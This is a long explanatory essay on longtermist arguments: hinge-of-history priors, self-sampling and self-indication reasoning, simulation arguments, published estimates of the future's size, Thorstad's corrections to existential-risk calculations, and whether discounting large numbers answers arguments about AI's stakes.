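The comparison with funny people ignores our knowledge that we would be among the first people in any vast future. Suppose that 10²⁴ people will live, and that the million most influential are all among the first 200 billion. Someone who doesn't know when they live has one chance in 10¹⁸ of being influential. Once they learn that they are among the first 200 billion, the chance rises to one in 200,000. Most of the improbability in the base-rate argument can therefore come from the improbability of being early, and ordinary experience provides enough evidence to overcome that, as it did in Yudkowsky's calculation with a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸. How improbable our influence is then depends largely on whether early people are the influential ones.

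MacAskill accepts that our period is unusual in ways that matter. Everyone lives on one planet, so a single disaster could kill them all. Any donation is a larger share of the world's resources than it would be in a galactic civilisation. One person can also reach almost everyone else immediately, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years.

The economy is growing unusually fast, too. Growth of even 2% a year can't last for 10,000 years, because the economy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If a few inventions decide humanity's future, people are more likely to find them while technology is advancing quickly. MacAskill considers this the best argument that we live at the most influential time in history. He says that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of rapid growth should see at least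 a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

But 10,000 years is 100 centuries, and an even split would give each of them only 0.1%. The argument favours the next few thousand years over the rest of the future, but not this century over the next. People may also live on only one planet for tens of thousands of years, and that has little to do with the risk Toby Ord rates highest, misaligned AI, which could follow people to other planets. MacAskill cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, with almost two thirds of it from misaligned AI. Rapid change might also make people who care about the distant future less influential, because it makes long-term plans less reliable.

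### Priors that favour early people

Ord, in a comment on MacAskill's post, argued that early times should get a higher prior. If humanity dies out or permanently fixes its values this century, nothing in a later century can decide its fate. Ord assumes that the chance of such an event is unknown but the same in every period. Under Laplace's law of succession, an event that hasn't happened in n periods has a chance of about 1 in n of happening in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000.

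He then measures history in lives instead of years. About one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived is alive today, so the coming century is more like a twentieth of human history, and the chance rises to about 5%. His preferred variant, which gives more weight to very high and very low rates, lowers the chance to 2.5%.

MacAskill replied that the same rule would give the first person ever born a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if billions more people were to follow. If there will be only three people, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the strongest. The answer also changes if the count starts with the first mammals or the first farmers.

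Ord said he would use the rule only when an early event rules out later ones, or when the size of the future population is radically unknown. He thought MacAskill's prior had an implausible consequence. If this century has almost no chance of being decisive, it also has almost no chance of ending in extinction or permanent lock-in, even after we consider the evidence for those dangers.

Ord conceded that his prior has a problem MacAskill's doesn't. If Laplace's rule is applied to centuries, humanity had only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without a decisive event. Someone unsure which prior to use should take this into account. Suppose they start with 10% confidence in Ord's approach and 90% in a prior that makes a decisive event very unlikely in any century. If they count in lives, 20 uneventful periods had a 1 in 21 chance under Ord's approach. Their confidence in it therefore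 falls to about 0.5%, and the chance of a decisive event in the next period is about 1 in 4,000. That is far below 5%, but still 250 times the one in a million that MacAskill suggested in his post for any one century.

Another commenter averaged over many simple patterns that influence might follow through history, such as a steady rise, a steady fall or a single peak. Assuming a vast future, the commenter estimated about a 2% chance that the most influential moment falls in the next ten centuries and a more than 50% chance that it has already passed.

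### Mogensen's objection to the random draw

The figure of one in 10¹⁸ assumes that humanity will have a vast future. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that Parfit did not assume this. Parfit thought we live at the hinge of history because humanity might not survive this period. If we knew that humanity would fill the galaxy, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Mogensen was responding to the version of MacAskill's paper in a 2022 book, which still called the claim "quite unlikely to be true".

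Mogensen prefers to say that the expected future population is astronomical, which can be true even if humanity may soon die out. That possibility changes the prior a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last and a 90% chance that 10²⁴ people are still to come. To get the prior, we work out the chance in each case and then average. If we are the last generation, a million people are one in 7,700 of us, so the average is at least 10% of that, or one in 77,000. Dividing a million by the expected population of about 10²⁴ would wrongly give roughly one in 10¹⁸. In symbols, the prior is the expected value of 1/N, where N is the population in millions, and not 1 divided by the expected value of N.

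MacAskill had accepted this point about averages in a March 2020 correction to his post. He said he had meant the prior for a future of a given length, and that the claim worth discussing was that we live at the most influential time *and* have an enormous future ahead. People who accept the time-of-perils or lock-in accounts should think this combination quite likely if humanity acts wisely.

In Mogensen's example, nearly all of the one in 77,000 comes from futures in which humanity ends now. The figure therefore helps show that we could easily live in dangerous times, but not that anyone can reduce the danger. If people today can cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, there is a one in 20 chance that humanity survives because of them, in which case a small group near the beginning of a vast future determines whether that future happens. The random draw counts heavily against being in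 that group, so Mogensen's correction doesn't resolve the disagreement about whether people today can do much.

### Will later people be more influential?

MacAskill also argues, without relying on priors, that our descendants will be able to do more good than we can if knowledge and moral understanding keep improving. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium. He had no idea how long humanity might last, and he probably thought slavery was natural. We would rather he had left his money to us than spent it on improving the distant future. The same is true to a lesser degree of someone in 1970, before anyone had the idea of a nuclear winter. MacAskill doesn't think people should therefore save forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each delay leaves less of the future to influence.

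A commenter on MacAskill's post thought he underestimated earlier generations. Pioneers of computing such as Alan Turing discussed advanced AI, and people in the early 20th century feared that germ warfare could cause an apocalypse. Starting a field of research also does far more good per person than making an established one 1% larger. Earlier altruists may have had better opportunities because few others were looking for them.

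Mogensen objects that the argument should compare spending with investing at a particular time, because that is the choice a donor faces. Suppose a pound did one unit of good in 1600 whether someone spent or invested it, and does ten units today either way. Spending has become ten times as effective, but that is no reason to save. The line between spending and investing is also unclear. Persuading people to abolish torture seems to count as spending in MacAskill's scheme, while persuading them to become altruists counts as investment.

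The inductive argument is also hard to reconcile with the base-rate argument. It implies that we are more influential than everyone who lived before us, which is improbable under the base-rate argument's assumption of a random draw.

### Two ways to reason about one's place in history

The random draw comes from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says you should reason as if you were a random pick from the actual observers in your reference class. The reference class is everyone you might, in some sense, have been. The main alternative is the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist.

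Suppose a fair coin decided which of two worlds exists. The small world contains 100 people and then ends. The large world contains the same 100 people, followed by 9,900 others whose existence depends on what the first 100 do. You learn that you are one of the first 100.

Under SSA, learning that you are early lowers the chance that you are in the large world from 1/2 to 1/101, because everyone in the small world is early but only one person in 100 is early in the large one. This is the Doomsday Argument. Under SIA, you start out thinking the large world is 100 times as probable as the small one, because it contains 100 times as many people. When you learn that you are early, the factors of 100 cancel out and the chance is 1/2 again. The table shows how many later people you should expect for different sizes of the large world.

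| Later people in the large world | Expected later people under SSA | Expected later people under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 98 | 4,950 |
| 1 million | 100 | 500,000 |
| 1 trillion | 100 | 500 billion |

SSA produces the same levelling off as a leverage penalty, and SIA removes it. But SIA doesn't show that early people are influential. Suppose the large world is certain to exist, and 100 of its 10,000 people decide what happens to everyone else. Those 100 might be the first to live, or scattered at random through history. Both versions have the same number of people in the same positions, so SIA doesn't make either more likely. MacAskill can therefore accept SIA, as he does, and still doubt that we are among the most influential people.

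SSA has strange consequences. In *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a puppy. The only people in existence firmly intend to create millions of others if it hits. If it did, they would be extraordinarily early among everyone who ever lives, so SSA implies that they should be confident the boulder will miss, even though their plans have no effect on it. SSA also needs a reference class, and Carlsmith thinks that nobody has explained what determines who belongs in it.

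The main objection to SIA concerns a "presumptuous philosopher". Suppose physicists have two equally good theories, and one implies a trillion times as many people in our situation as the other. A philosopher who uses SIA will be almost certain of that theory before any experiment. If an experiment then favours the other theory by a billion to one, the philosopher will still think the larger universe is 1,000 times as likely. Carlsmith thinks this is a serious problem but that SSA has worse ones, including similar overconfidence.

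SIA doesn't fully restore confidence in a vast future, either. It favours worlds in which many civilisations reach our stage, but we see no sign that any of them spread through space. Carlsmith notes that SIA therefore gives us reason to think that whatever stops them usually happens after our stage. SIA also seems to make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many people with exactly our evidence, and then the calculations break down.

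### A future full of copies of the present

A vast future might also contain many people who wrongly think that they came before it. If later civilisations simulate the period before space settlement in enough detail, the simulated people will see what we see. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Brian Tomasik (2016) argued that this greatly reduces the advantage of working for the far future. A real early human may influence everything that comes later, but a simulated one probably can't, because most simulations are likely to be short. Running many short simulations takes no more computing power than running a single long one.

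Suppose we count all life on Earth in the next century or two as one unit, and a civilisation like ours goes on to contain N units. Suppose also that a thousandth of that life consists of simulated Earths from our period, each with one unit. If we are equally likely to be on any of these Earths, we can calculate how much future life we should expect to be able to influence.

| Units of future life (N) | Simulated Earths for each real one | Chance that ours is real | Expected units we can influence |
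|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 999 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | about 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 |

If F is the fraction of future life in such simulations and N is the size of the future, our expected influence is N/(1 + FN), which can never exceed 1/F. If N is already 1/F, making the future a billion times larger only about doubles our expected influence.

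Tomasik's full calculation, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published, compares helping the far future with helping beings alive now. He guesses that a ten-thousandth of future life will be in simulations of the past and that a hundredth of those will cover our period, so F is one in a million. He multiplies the value of the far future by 10,000 because some digital minds might have much more intense experiences, then divides by 1,000 because distant beings are harder to help reliably. By these estimates, the far future is 10 million times as important as the near term. Without any simulations, a far future 10³⁰ times as large as the present would be 10³¹ times as important. Tomasik stresses that his inputs are very uncertain and that different inputs could bring the ratio below 1.

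Tomasik gets the same ratio without SSA by assuming that all your copies decide as you do. If you help your neighbours, your copies help theirs on every simulated Earth. In the last row of the table, a trillion units are still at stake in the far future, but helping people now does good on about a billion Earths, so the far future is again only 1,000 times as important. On this view, simulations make ordinary help far more valuable than it appears, without reducing our influence over the future.

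### Objections to the simulation argument

The levelling off depends on F staying the same as the future grows. Suppose each civilisation runs 1,000 simulated Earths, however large it becomes. The chance that ours is real then stays at 1 in 1,001, and our expected influence grows in proportion to N. Tomasik thinks it unreasonable to be confident that F is extremely small, but he also says it is very hard to predict how advanced civilisations will use their computing power.

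The argument also assumes that simulated people are conscious and that their simulations end early. If some simulations last as long as real civilisations, simulated people can shape a long future too. Tomasik replies that a civilisation can't simulate more life than its computers can support, so the simulated futures we might influence are probably smaller in total than the real ones.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody will ever run such simulations. Under SSA, we then have at least a 10% chance of being real, and in the last row of the table our expected influence rises from 1,000 units to about 100 billion. Tomasik accepts that this reply might work for people who think of themselves as a single copy. But if all the copies act together, helping people now still does good on an expected 900 million Earths, so the far future is only about 1,100 times as important. SIA gives the same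 ratio, because it strongly favours the possibility in which a billion simulated Earths exist. Here SIA removes most of early people's influence over a vast future, which it preserved in the coin example.

MacAskill's post adds that our descendants would probably simulate the most influential period most often, just as historians study the industrial revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. If we seem to live in that period, we have a reason to suspect that we are simulated, though he was reluctant to rely on this explanation when ordinary bad reasoning could explain why we seem to live then. A commenter replied with an example in which people in that period can influence 10⁶⁰ future lives and simulators recreate their own lives 10⁵⁰ times. The real people's influence is still 10 billion times as large as everything at stake for their copies. This agrees with Tomasik's formula if F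 is 10⁻¹⁰, so the disagreement is about how common such simulations will be.

Carlsmith finds it unclear whether simulation arguments defeat the case for prioritising the far future or only weaken it. He thinks that if we are real, simulated people like us almost certainly don't vastly outnumber real ones. That rules out some of the large futures we might hope to bring about, but not a vast future with few simulations of our period. If we are simulated, our choices might also affect the people who run the simulation, and Tomasik's calculation leaves out such effects.

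Nick Bostrom argued that we are probably simulated if simulated people like us greatly outnumber real ones, but he thought there was only about a one in three chance that they do. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has a stronger argument, which Riley Harris explains in *Summary: Simulation expectation*. Thomas uses the expected ratio of simulated people like us to real ones. Suppose that, if we are real, there is a 1% chance that our descendants will simulate a million people like us for every real one. The expected ratio is then at least 10,000 to 1. Thomas proves that the odds that we are simulated are at least that high, if our other evidence has almost no bearing on the question.

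Carlsmith replies that we can reject the 1%. If there are a million simulated people for every real one, we are almost certainly simulated, so assuming that we are real should make us doubt that there are so many. Suppose we give such a world a 1% chance before we ask whether we are real. Under SSA, assuming that we are real lowers that chance to about one in 100 million. The expected ratio of simulated to real people is then 0.01 to 1, and the probability that we are simulated is about 1%. SIA instead gives Thomas's answer of 10,000 to 1, because it gives more weight to the world with more people like us.

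It is also hard to say which evidence should count. Our universe seems to have been lifeless for billions of years, but simulators would probably not simulate all that time. If we treat the universe's age as known, very few simulations match our evidence. Harris suggests that Thomas can avoid this problem by counting only the universe's apparent age as evidence, though that raises complicated questions about what our evidence is.

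Even if the odds that we are simulated were 10,000 to 1, the stakes would be enormous. A person with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, who if real could decide whether 10²⁴ people ever live, would affect 10²⁰ of them in expectation. That number stays bounded for larger possible futures only if the odds of being simulated rise in proportion to the future's size, which requires simulators to keep devoting the same share of their resources to people like us.

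## How well do published estimates of the future's size hold up?

Arguments about a vast future usually rely on a few published estimates of its size. Each estimate is the product of several inputs, such as the number of stars people could reach and the number of lives each star could support. A sceptic can therefore check the inputs one at a time, as GiveWell did with the deworming spreadsheet, instead of discounting the total just because it is large.

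### How Bostrom reaches 10⁵⁸ lives

Bostrom's largest estimate comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagined self-copying probes leaving the solar system at up to 99% of the speed of light. The universe is expanding ever faster, so most galaxies will move out of reach before a probe can arrive. Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the result as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars that humanity could reach, which could support about 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones.

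Bostrom reached the biological figure by assuming that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on or make habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. That is 10¹⁶ century-long lives per planet. He reached the digital figure by again assuming that computers powered by the stars would simulate human minds.

| Input | Bostrom's value | Where it comes from |
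|---|---|---|
| Stars within reach | 10²⁰ | Astronomical measurements and an assumed travel speed |
| Power output of a star like the Sun | 10²⁶ watts | Measurement |
| Time a star shines | 10¹⁸ seconds | Well-tested theory |
| Computer operations per second from each star | 10⁴⁷ | Designs that nobody has built |
| Operations per second for one human mind | 10¹⁸ | A guess based on brain anatomy |

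Together, the computers would perform about 10⁸⁵ operations. A mind needs about 10²⁷ for a century of experience, which leaves room for 10⁵⁸ lives.

Mistakes about the stars would make little difference to the estimate. The Sun will shine for about a third as long as the table assumes, and stars that last longer are dimmer, but correcting this would remove only one or two of the 58 zeros. The computing figures are much less certain. Bostrom's 2014 figure for each star is 100,000 times the 10⁴² operations per second he used in 2003, because the later design uses close to the minimum energy physically possible for a calculation.

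Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an online encyclopedia entry, keeps the figure of 10⁴² and reaches about 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each, a millionth of Bostrom's total. The entry assumes 100 billion neurons per mind, 1,000 connections per neuron and 100 operations per second for each connection, and calls this a "standard handwavy estimate". It also says that 100 operations per second is probably too few to simulate a connection faithfully.

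Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives assumes that digital minds can live lives as valuable as ours. Without that assumption, the total falls to 10³⁵. Bostrom also assumed that no alien civilisation would take any of the stars. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the passage cited Robin Hanson's theory that fast-expanding civilisations are probably common, which would leave humanity a smaller share. Another commenter suggested dividing the total by 1,000, which would still leave 10⁵⁵ lives.

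### From possible lives to expected lives

Newberry (2021) pointed out in *How many lives does the future hold?* that such figures describe how many people could exist rather than how many we should expect. He first considered a future in which people never leave Earth. The UN projects a population of about 11 billion in 2100, and mammal species typically last one to ten million years. If humanity lasts a million years at that population, and each person lives a century, about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) people are still to come.

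Newberry considers this conservative because it could be too low by much more than it could be too high. Human-made dangers can reduce a million-year future to nothing, but better protection could extend it to a billion years. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) makes the same point about population. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number of future people, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises it a hundredfold.

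Estimates are much larger when they assume that people leave Earth. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so Newberry multiplied Earth's population by two billion and got about 2 × 10¹⁹ people for the solar system. He treated every duration between a million and five billion years as equally likely, which gives an average of 2.5 billion years and a total of about 10²⁷ lives. The Sun's output has been measured, but Newberry assumed that people would collect nearly all of it and keep having children until they had used it up.

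Newberry's figure for the Milky Way contains a mistake. He says he multiplied the solar system's capacity of about 10¹⁹ lives per century by the galaxy's 10¹¹ stars. That makes 10³⁰, but he reports 10²⁵, and Greaves and MacAskill copied the lower figure into their table. Both papers therefore give a total of 10³⁶ lives for the galaxy, when Newberry's stated method gives about 10⁴¹. Like some of the deworming errors, this one made the estimate too low.

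Newberry estimates 10³⁰ expected lives overall. He also describes an extremely cautious reader who gives solar-system settlement one chance in 10,000, rules out anything larger, and expects only a trillionth of humanity's resources to support digital minds. Newberry reports that this reader should still expect 10²⁸ lives, but the inputs he lists multiply to only about 10²³.

Greaves and MacAskill explain that cautious probabilities have little effect because, when possible futures differ in size by many powers of ten, the largest one with any real chance supplies nearly all of the expected total. Even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives. According to a *Paper summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum, they conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ lives, equivalent to one chance in 1,000 of the solar-system scenario. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal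 and Expansive Longtermism*, give 10¹⁶ lives as a typical lower-end estimate, equivalent to one chance in 100 billion of the same scenario. The difference between the two figures therefore depends much less on astronomy than on the probability assigned to the largest futures.

Greaves and MacAskill defend a probability above zero by asking readers whether learning that civilisation had spread across many solar systems would surprise them as much as winning the lottery. Many readers will say no. But the scenario also requires a population close to the most that the available energy could support, for billions of years, and someone who thinks a few settlements are likely can still doubt the rest.

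### A constant risk of extinction

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that these estimates leave out something more important than the number of stars. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, asks what happens if humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The chance of surviving one more century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of further centuries is the sum

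(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r,

which is close to 1/r when r is small. If the risk is 0.1% per century, humanity can expect 999 more centuries. If it is 20%, humanity can expect only four.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk but can't change the risk in later ones. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it can expect 1/r centuries, including the one it has just survived. The expected gain is

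f × r × 1/r = f centuries.

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century, or ten billion lives at Newberry's population figure, however long humanity could in principle last.

Many people who want to prioritise extinction risk also argue that the risk is high. In this model, a higher risk does not strengthen their case, and it weakens the case if we measure the reduction in percentage points. Removing one percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%, because when the risk is high, a world that escapes one danger will probably soon face another.

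A gain measured in fractions of a century can still be worth its cost. If $10 billion removed a thousandth of this century's risk, it would save an expected ten million lives at $1,000 each. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bednets at about $4,000. Thorstad accepts that some work on extinction risk may be this cost-effective, but he objects to the claim that its value is astronomical.

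The model also assumes that every century is equally valuable. If people settle space in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the value of a century might grow with it. This growth can make the stakes astronomical, but only if the risk is already low. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 60 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and about 75 million times as much if it is 0.2%.

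Even a permanent reduction in risk adds little when the remaining risk is high. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would add five ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine tenths would add 45 centuries.

### Three corrections to published calculations

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applied this reasoning to published calculations. The first mistake he describes is confusing the risk in one period with the risk over all time. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. His multiplication is correct, but he treats a tiny reduction in risk as a tiny extra chance of surviving for a billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to face a risk of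 less than two in a million per century. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century.

The gain from a safer century is the reduction in this century's risk, times the chance of a long future if humanity survives the century, times the number of lives in that future. Bostrom's calculation in effect sets the chance of a long future to 100%. If that chance is 1%, his reduction in risk is worth a million lives instead of 100 million. If the risk stays at 1% in every century, the chance of a long future is practically zero.

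Thorstad next corrects for background risk, the risk from all the dangers that a project doesn't address. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level in every century. They assumed a population of ten billion for a million years. If such a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each century, their method gives a cost of $0.50 per year of life. But other dangers could end that million-year future early. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to $200, or to $1,000 if the money reduces biological risk only in this century. Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities is about $100. If the total risk is 1%, reducing biological risk only in this century costs $50 per year of life, so biosecurity is still more cost-effective than those charities.

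Background risk has a similar effect on estimates of the future's size. The table is adapted from Thorstad's recalculation.

| Scenario | Lives per century | Total lives without extinction | Expected lives at 1% risk per century | Expected lives at 20% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth for a billion years (Bostrom) | 10⁹ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Earth for a million years (Newberry) | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
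| Solar system (Newberry) | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Milky Way (Newberry) | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The last two rows still look astronomical because Thorstad assumes, to be generous, that humanity fills the solar system or the galaxy immediately. If filling the galaxy took 100,000 years, humanity's chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 23,000 at a risk of 1% per century, and 1 in 10⁹⁷ at a risk of 20%.

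Thorstad also argues that the estimates confuse the number of people a place could support with the number likely to live there. He draws on a chapter by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Fertility has fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries. If it settles at 1.66 worldwide, Geruso and Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. At that rate, each generation is about a fifth smaller than the last, so all later generations together total only about four times the present one.

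That projection is thousands of times smaller than Newberry's 100 trillion. It also changes which disasters matter. In another chapter of the collection, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that wars and famines in the coming decades could prevent between a hundredth and a tenth as many future lives as extinction would.

Geruso and Spears's projection extends current behaviour over many centuries, and Thorstad advises readers to treat such forecasts with some doubt. If someone gives even a 1% chance to Newberry's scenario of a steady population for a million years, the expected number of future people is about a trillion, more than 30 times what Geruso and Spears project. Digital minds could avoid the projected population decline because their makers could program them to multiply. Thorstad notes that someone who wants the future population to be very large might care more about digital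 minds than about humans, and leaves readers to decide what to make of that.

In a model by Christian Tarsney, the value of the future depends more on extinction risk than on the speed of settlement. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on health with spending it to make humanity more likely to survive the next thousand years, after which settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The second option does more good if later extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then allows each new colony a thousand years to grow before anyone moves on, which makes settlement 20 times slower, and finds that the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century. At any given time, the slower settlers have reached about 1/8,000 as many stars, but cutting the risk to a ninth is enough to compensate, because the value of the future is roughly proportional to the cube of the speed divided by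 the fourth power of the risk.

### The time of perils

High present risk and an astronomical future are compatible if the time of perils hypothesis is right and the danger is temporary. Suppose that the risk is r per century for N centuries and then falls permanently to s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

f × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 − s)/s centuries.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than one century. In the second part, f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and (1 − s)/s is the number of safe centuries humanity can then expect. The table shows the gain, in centuries, from removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%.

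| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 16,000 | 2,700 | 0.5 |

Without the hypothesis, the same action is worth a tenth of a century. Its value is large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to facing a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend. It makes sense to do a lot to survive the weekend if a long life will follow. If the danger lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do today, so it probably makes more sense to enjoy the time you have.

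Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would reduce risk enough. Even a united world, for example, would have less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction as China or India has now, because each already contains more than 15% of the world's people.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, risk can rise for centuries and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who think the risk is high blame technology. Safety research can also create risks, since equipment that pushes asteroids away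 from Earth could push them towards it. Aschenbrenner's main result assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

Space settlement would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for all risks combined. Thorstad thinks that a misaligned AI or an engineered disease could follow people to nearby planets, and that settling distant stars would take too long to end the danger soon. Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of settlement in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, though he too suspects that humanity needs a "real game-changer" to survive in the long run.

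Settlement helps less if one disaster can reach everyone. If ten colonies each had an independent 20% risk of dying out per century, all ten would die out in the same century only about once in ten million centuries. But if a single danger had a 1% chance per century of killing everyone in all ten, the total risk per century would be at least 1%, as in the first row of the table.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by helping a single authority manage every other risk, because he thought it raised too many questions to settle in the same paper. His doubts that wisdom, wealth or space settlement will end the period therefore don't show that the danger will last.

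### How much does a small chance of safety restore?

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Thorstad's corrections do not shrink the estimates enough to defeat the case for reducing extinction risk. Its reasoning is that we should give some real probability to a future in which the risk is close to zero, and that even a small probability of such a future keeps the expected value very high.

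The time of perils table supports this reply up to a point. Suppose someone gives only a 1% chance to a future in which the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century. That possibility adds 1.6 centuries to the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, which is 16 times what the constant-risk model gives. With ten billion people per century, it is worth 16 billion lives. This is large but far below 10²⁴, which would require either a much lower risk or a much larger population.

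Each tenfold fall in later risk makes the safe future about ten times longer, so whether the expected value keeps growing depends on how quickly our confidence falls as the supposed risk gets lower, as it did with the mugger. If someone gives a 1% chance to a later risk of 0.01%, and a 0.01% chance to a later risk of one in a million, each possibility adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value. If the second possibility has more than a 0.01% chance, it adds more than the first.

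Under a general 1/N prior, belief would have to fall that fast for no stated reason, but here people can argue about what would make humanity safe. A later risk of 0.01% is about Ord's estimate for natural hazards alone, so reaching it would mean removing almost every human-made danger, and a lower figure would also require protection from nature. Those seem to be separate achievements, which is a reason for belief to fall, but a single change could achieve both. If people lived around many stars, too far apart for any one disaster to reach them all, the risk might fall directly from 1% to one in a billion. Belief in the lowest risks would then level off at the chance that such a civilisation is possible, just as belief in the mugger's largest promises levelled off at the chance that his magic was real.

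Thorstad also warns that if published calculations omit three factors this large, they probably omit others. Some of those could raise the value of the future. A general discount can allow for unknown errors without identifying them. The mistake in Newberry's galactic estimate made the number 100,000 times too small, and a reader who lowered the figure just because it was large would have made it less accurate.

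## Is discounting a fair reply to arguments about AI's stakes?

People who want more work on AI safety often cite both a serious risk of disaster and an enormous number of future lives. Critics reply that multiplying a tiny probability by a number that large can justify anything. Both sides are partly right, because the usual argument combines four claims, and a magnitude discount affects some much more than others.

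| Claim | Effect of a magnitude discount |
|---|---|
| AI may cause a catastrophe | None directly, because the number of possible victims doesn't determine how AI systems behave |
| The catastrophe could kill the 8 billion people now alive | Almost none, because governments count their populations |
| It would also prevent a vast number of future lives | Large, because the number is a product of uncertain guesses |
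| A particular donation, law or career would change the outcome | Large if the claim has little evidence behind it, because few people are in a position to affect so many others |

A claim about the chance of catastrophe still needs evidence. People can exaggerate a probability as easily as a number of lives, and a listener who suspects this should lower their estimate of the probability. But they should lower it because the evidence is weak, not because the harm would be large. The physicists in Yudkowsky's example could not conclude that an atomic bomb was safe just because igniting the atmosphere would kill everyone.

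Pascal's mugger can promise any number of happy days, but a person who warns of human extinction can't raise the stakes beyond the deaths of everyone now alive unless they also count future generations.

### The case for calling it a mugging

Critics most often quote Bostrom's arithmetic from 2013. He considered a future of 10⁵² lives, most of them digital, and gave that figure a 1% chance of being correct. He then supposed someone could reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He wrote that this reduction was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually multiply to 10³⁰ lives, so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. Even an error that large doesn't change his conclusion.

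The journalist Dylan Matthews attacked this reasoning in 2015, after a weekend at Google with members of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints part of his article, in which he says that when he questioned the focus on AI, people often told him that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it. Karnofsky had met people who reasoned in the same way about extinction, so Matthews was describing a view that people really held.

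Matthews replied with the example of a wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless someone gives him $10 to cast a spell. If there is even a 10⁻¹⁷ percent chance that he is right, paying him saves about 10³² lives in expectation, by Matthews's calculation. Nobody thinks that we should pay, so something must be wrong with the reasoning.

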